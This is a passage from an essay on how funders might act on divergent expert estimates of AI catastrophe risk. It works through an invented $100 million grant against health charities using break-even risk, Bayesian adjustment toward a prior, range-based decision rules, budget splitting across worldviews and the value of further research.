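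Mixing halves the average because it breaks up the consistently pessimistic sets of answers that produce the highest totals. This may be an improvement if some people are gloomy about everything. But if they give high answers to several premises because they think society will handle AI badly, mixing removes a real connection between those answers.

Bates's point about the distribution holds despite both objections, and it matters to funders. Consider a grant that lowers the odds of catastrophe by 1%. If the risk is 50%, the grant reduces it by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the risk is 1% or 99%, the reduction is only about a hundredth of a point. A funder who is certain the risk is 50% and a funder who thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99% would both give an estimate of 50%, but the first could expect about 25 times as much risk reduction from the grant.

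Bates didn't think a 1.6% risk was a reason to stop spending. A bone marrow donor facing a 1.6% chance of death would think very hard before agreeing. Bates thought most work on AI risk that was cost-effective before the essay would remain so, because the field is young and probably has many good opportunities left.

### What a $100 million grant might buy

An invented example shows when the spread would change a decision. A funder has $100 million. It can give the money to health charities that save a life for $5,000, the figure Thorstad used, and save 20,000 people. Or it can pay for work that reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by a thousandth of its size, for example from 5% to 4.995%. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, and assuming that the catastrophe would kill them all, the expected number of lives saved is:

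8 billion × risk × share of the risk removed

At Carlsmith's 5%, that comes to 400,000 lives, or $250 per life. The two grants are equally good when the risk is 0.25%. Ten of the twelve reviewers gave estimates above that, and every average in the pooling table is also above it, the lowest being 0.45%. The differences among these ten reviewers' estimates don't change which grant is better.

It does for the other two. At Thorstad's estimate, saving a life through the AI grant costs $62.5 million. Even if $100 million eliminated the risk, it would save only 1,600 lives in expectation, at $62,500 each. On his figure, a funder with this bar should pay at most $8 million to eliminate the risk.

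Nobody knows whether $100 million would remove a thousandth of the risk, so the next table also shows the cost per life if the grant is ten times more or less effective than that.

| Estimate of the risk | Removes a hundredth | Removes a thousandth | Removes a ten-thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad, 0.00002% | $6.25 million | $62.5 million | $625 million |
| Anonymous 2, 0.001% | $125,000 | $1.25 million | $12.5 million |
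| Garfinkel, 0.4% | $313 | $3,125 | $31,250 |
| Wallace and Anonymous 1, 2% | $63 | $625 | $6,250 |
| *Carlsmith*, 5% | $25 | $250 | $2,500 |
| Lifland, 30% | $4 | $42 | $417 |
| Soares, 77% | $2 | $16 | $162 |
| **Risk at which the grants are equal** | 0.025% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

If the AI grant removes a hundredth of the risk, it comes out ahead under the same ten reviewers' estimates. If it removes a ten-thousandth, it does so under only six. In that case it still comes out ahead by the arithmetic mean and the median, but no longer by the geometric mean of odds.

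In the formula, a tenfold error in how much the grant achieves throws off the result as much as a tenfold error in the risk. Open Philanthropy collected twelve careful opinions about the risk. To turn them into a budget, it would have needed something similar on tractability, meaning how much a given sum of money would reduce the risk. One person who worked in the field complained that the Future Fund's contest had the same gap. The contest paid for better estimates of the danger, but solutions would still be needed even if those estimates changed a lot.

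Some grants may also increase the risk, for instance by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. If the grant has a 60% chance of removing a thousandth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding the same amount, it removes only a fifth of a thousandth on average. The break-even risk then rises to 1.25%, which is higher than Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's estimates but lower than those of eight other reviewers.

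The example also favors the AI grant in another way. Health charities mostly save young children, while many people alive today will be old by the time a catastrophe happens, or will already have died of something else. The catastrophe Carlsmith describes could also leave many people alive but powerless. If we count each person as half a life for these reasons, the break-even risk doubles to 0.5%. Garfinkel's estimate is then too low to justify the grant, and Aschenbrenner's equals the break-even risk.

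Counting future generations, however, raises the value of the AI grant. At Thorstad's estimate, the grant would match the health charities only if preventing the catastrophe saved about 100 trillion lives. Some longtermists expect the future to contain that many. But at a 10% risk per century, the expected future is nine more centuries, which would contain only 90 billion lives at 10 billion per century, roughly a thousandth of the number required. Thorstad's doubts about the long-run future therefore matter a great deal to a funder who accepts his estimate, but hardly at all to one who accepts Carlsmith's.

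Deciding whether to make one grant is also easier than deciding how large the whole budget should be. Funders take the best opportunities first, so later money usually achieves less. If each doubling of the budget removes the same share of the risk, the ideal budget is proportional to the risk. A funder who would spend $1 billion if the risk were Garfinkel's 0.4% should then spend $75 billion if it were Lifland's 30%. Despite that gap, both reviewers would agree that the first $100 million was well spent.

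Coefficient Giving, a large funder, says a shortage of staff time is the main thing keeping it from achieving more. As long as that's true, raising the risk estimate from 5% to 30% would not by itself let its staff find and assess six times as many grants, though it might affect which causes the organisation hires people for.

### Trusting the estimate only in part

The simple comparison takes each estimate at face value, and there are good reasons not to. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, argued in 2011 that donors should combine a rough calculation with what they already believe about similar opportunities. The less reliable the calculation, the closer they should stay to their prior, meaning their starting belief. In the simplest version:

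revised estimate = prior + *w* × (calculation − prior)

The weight *w* is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior's variance and the variance of the calculation's error. If the typical error is as large as the typical variation among grants, *w* is a half. If the error is three times as large, *w* is a tenth.

In the invented example, the funder might start by believing that speculative grants of $100 million save 2,000 lives on average, a tenth of what the health charities achieve. Carlsmith's 5% gives a calculated 400,000 lives, so the revised estimate exceeds the charities' 20,000 if the calculation gets a weight of at least 4.5%. Garfinkel's 0.4% gives only 32,000 lives, so the calculation would need a weight of 60%. A funder who distrusts all such calculations could therefore make the grant using Carlsmith's estimate but reject it using Garfinkel's, although both estimates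 pass the simple test.

This approach reduces spending on AI risk if the funder starts out sceptical and the case for the grant depends on a large, uncertain estimate. It can also increase spending. A funder who initially expected the grant to save 2,000 lives and then read only Thorstad's review would calculate that it saves about two, but shouldn't fully believe that lower number. Choosing the prior is the hard part. Someone who compares AI safety with other speculative charity projects will start with a much lower estimate than someone who compares it with early work on other dangerous technologies, and the formula doesn't determine which comparison is right.

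### Keeping a range

A funder can compare the grants at several probabilities instead of pooling the estimates. If the better grant depends on the probability, the funder needs a rule for choosing. A cautious rule is to make the AI grant only if it beats the health charities at every probability in the range. Another is to minimise regret, the number of lives lost by making the wrong choice. The table shows which grant to make under each rule.

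| Rule | 0.00002% to 77% | 0.4% to 30% | 0.4% to 30%, if the AI grant is ten times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose AI only if it wins at every probability | Health | AI | Health |
| Make the largest possible regret as small as possible | AI | AI | AI |

Across the full range of estimates, the AI grant saves from about two lives to about 6 million. Either Thorstad's or Anonymous 2's estimate is enough for the cautious rule to reject it. The regret rule accepts it because of the highest estimates, since failing to save 6 million lives is far worse than failing to save 20,000. Each rule's result depends on one end of the range, so anyone who can add an extreme estimate can change the result.

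A funder that uses a range must first decide which estimates are reasonable to include. Leaving out the two lowest and the two highest gives 0.4% to 30%, and both rules then favour the AI grant if it removes a thousandth of the risk. If it removes only a ten-thousandth, the rules disagree again. Using a range supports more spending when even the lowest believable estimate is high enough to justify the grant, or when the funder cares most about avoiding a huge missed opportunity, and less when the funder insists on a good result in every case.

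### Dividing the money

A funder can also avoid relying entirely on one answer by splitting its budget between worldviews, meaning broad sets of beliefs about what matters and which evidence to trust. One part of the budget might go to programmes with measured results, and another to preventing catastrophes that have never happened. The funder then chooses the best grants for each part by the standards of that worldview.

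Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's letter that the organisation still faces some "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". It also tries to equalise marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one fund as in another. It's on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and GiveWell (2025) announced that Coefficient Giving would set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommended programmes. We can't work out from these sums how likely the funder thinks a catastrophe is, because they also depend on how many good grants it finds in each area.

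If each of the twelve reviewers controlled an equal share of the $100 million and gave it to whichever grant their own estimate favoured, AI would get about $83 million and health about $17 million. If the AI grant were a tenth as effective, each would get $50 million. Splitting the money this way lowers spending on AI when a simple calculation would have given AI everything, and raises it when the calculation would have given AI nothing. It also limits the influence of extreme estimates. Thorstad would control a twelfth of the money whether his estimate was 0.00002% or 0.2%, as would Soares at either 77% or 30%.

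The drawback is that some money goes to grants the funder expects to do less good. If the arithmetic mean of 16.8% is the right probability, moving $17 million from the AI grant to health saves about 3,400 people but forgoes saving about 230,000 in expectation. A funder that accepts this loss has to think that the calculation could easily be wrong in ways the probabilities don't capture, or that it owes something to people who have a strong claim on its help now.

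### Paying to find out more

Bates recommended that funders spend significantly more on learning whether the risk is high or low. That is worth doing only if the answer could change what they fund.

Suppose a funder thinks Thorstad and Carlsmith are equally likely to have the right number. With no further information, it should choose the AI grant, which saves 200,000 people on average. If a study showed that Thorstad was right, the funder could switch to health charities and save 20,000 people instead of none. There is a 50% chance of that, so a study certain to reveal who was right is worth 10,000 lives, or $50 million at $5,000 per life. No real study would be so conclusive, but even one with a 1-in-20 chance of settling the matter would be worth $2.5 million, about eleven times the prize money in Open Philanthropy's contest.

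Suppose the funder is undecided between Garfinkel's 0.4% and Lifland's 30%. The AI grant is better at either figure, so the study is worth nothing for this decision. But if the AI grant removes only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the health grant is better at Garfinkel's figure and the AI grant at Lifland's, and a conclusive study would be worth $42 million. A funder therefore needs at least a rough idea of how much of the risk a grant would remove before it can tell whether better risk estimates are worth buying. It may learn more by checking what its past grants achieved, or by paying for small trials of several approaches, than by asking another twelve people for the probability of catastrophe.

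Holding money back to wait for research makes sense only if the results will arrive in time and the money will be as useful later. The experience so far isn't encouraging, since the sceptics and worriers who argued for eight weeks barely changed their estimates. Coefficient Giving also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. If that's right, a funder should make its best grants while the research continues, provided most of the estimates it considers reasonable pass the break-even test. If most of them fail, or pass only on optimistic assumptions about what the money would achieve, it has a better case for paying for the research first.
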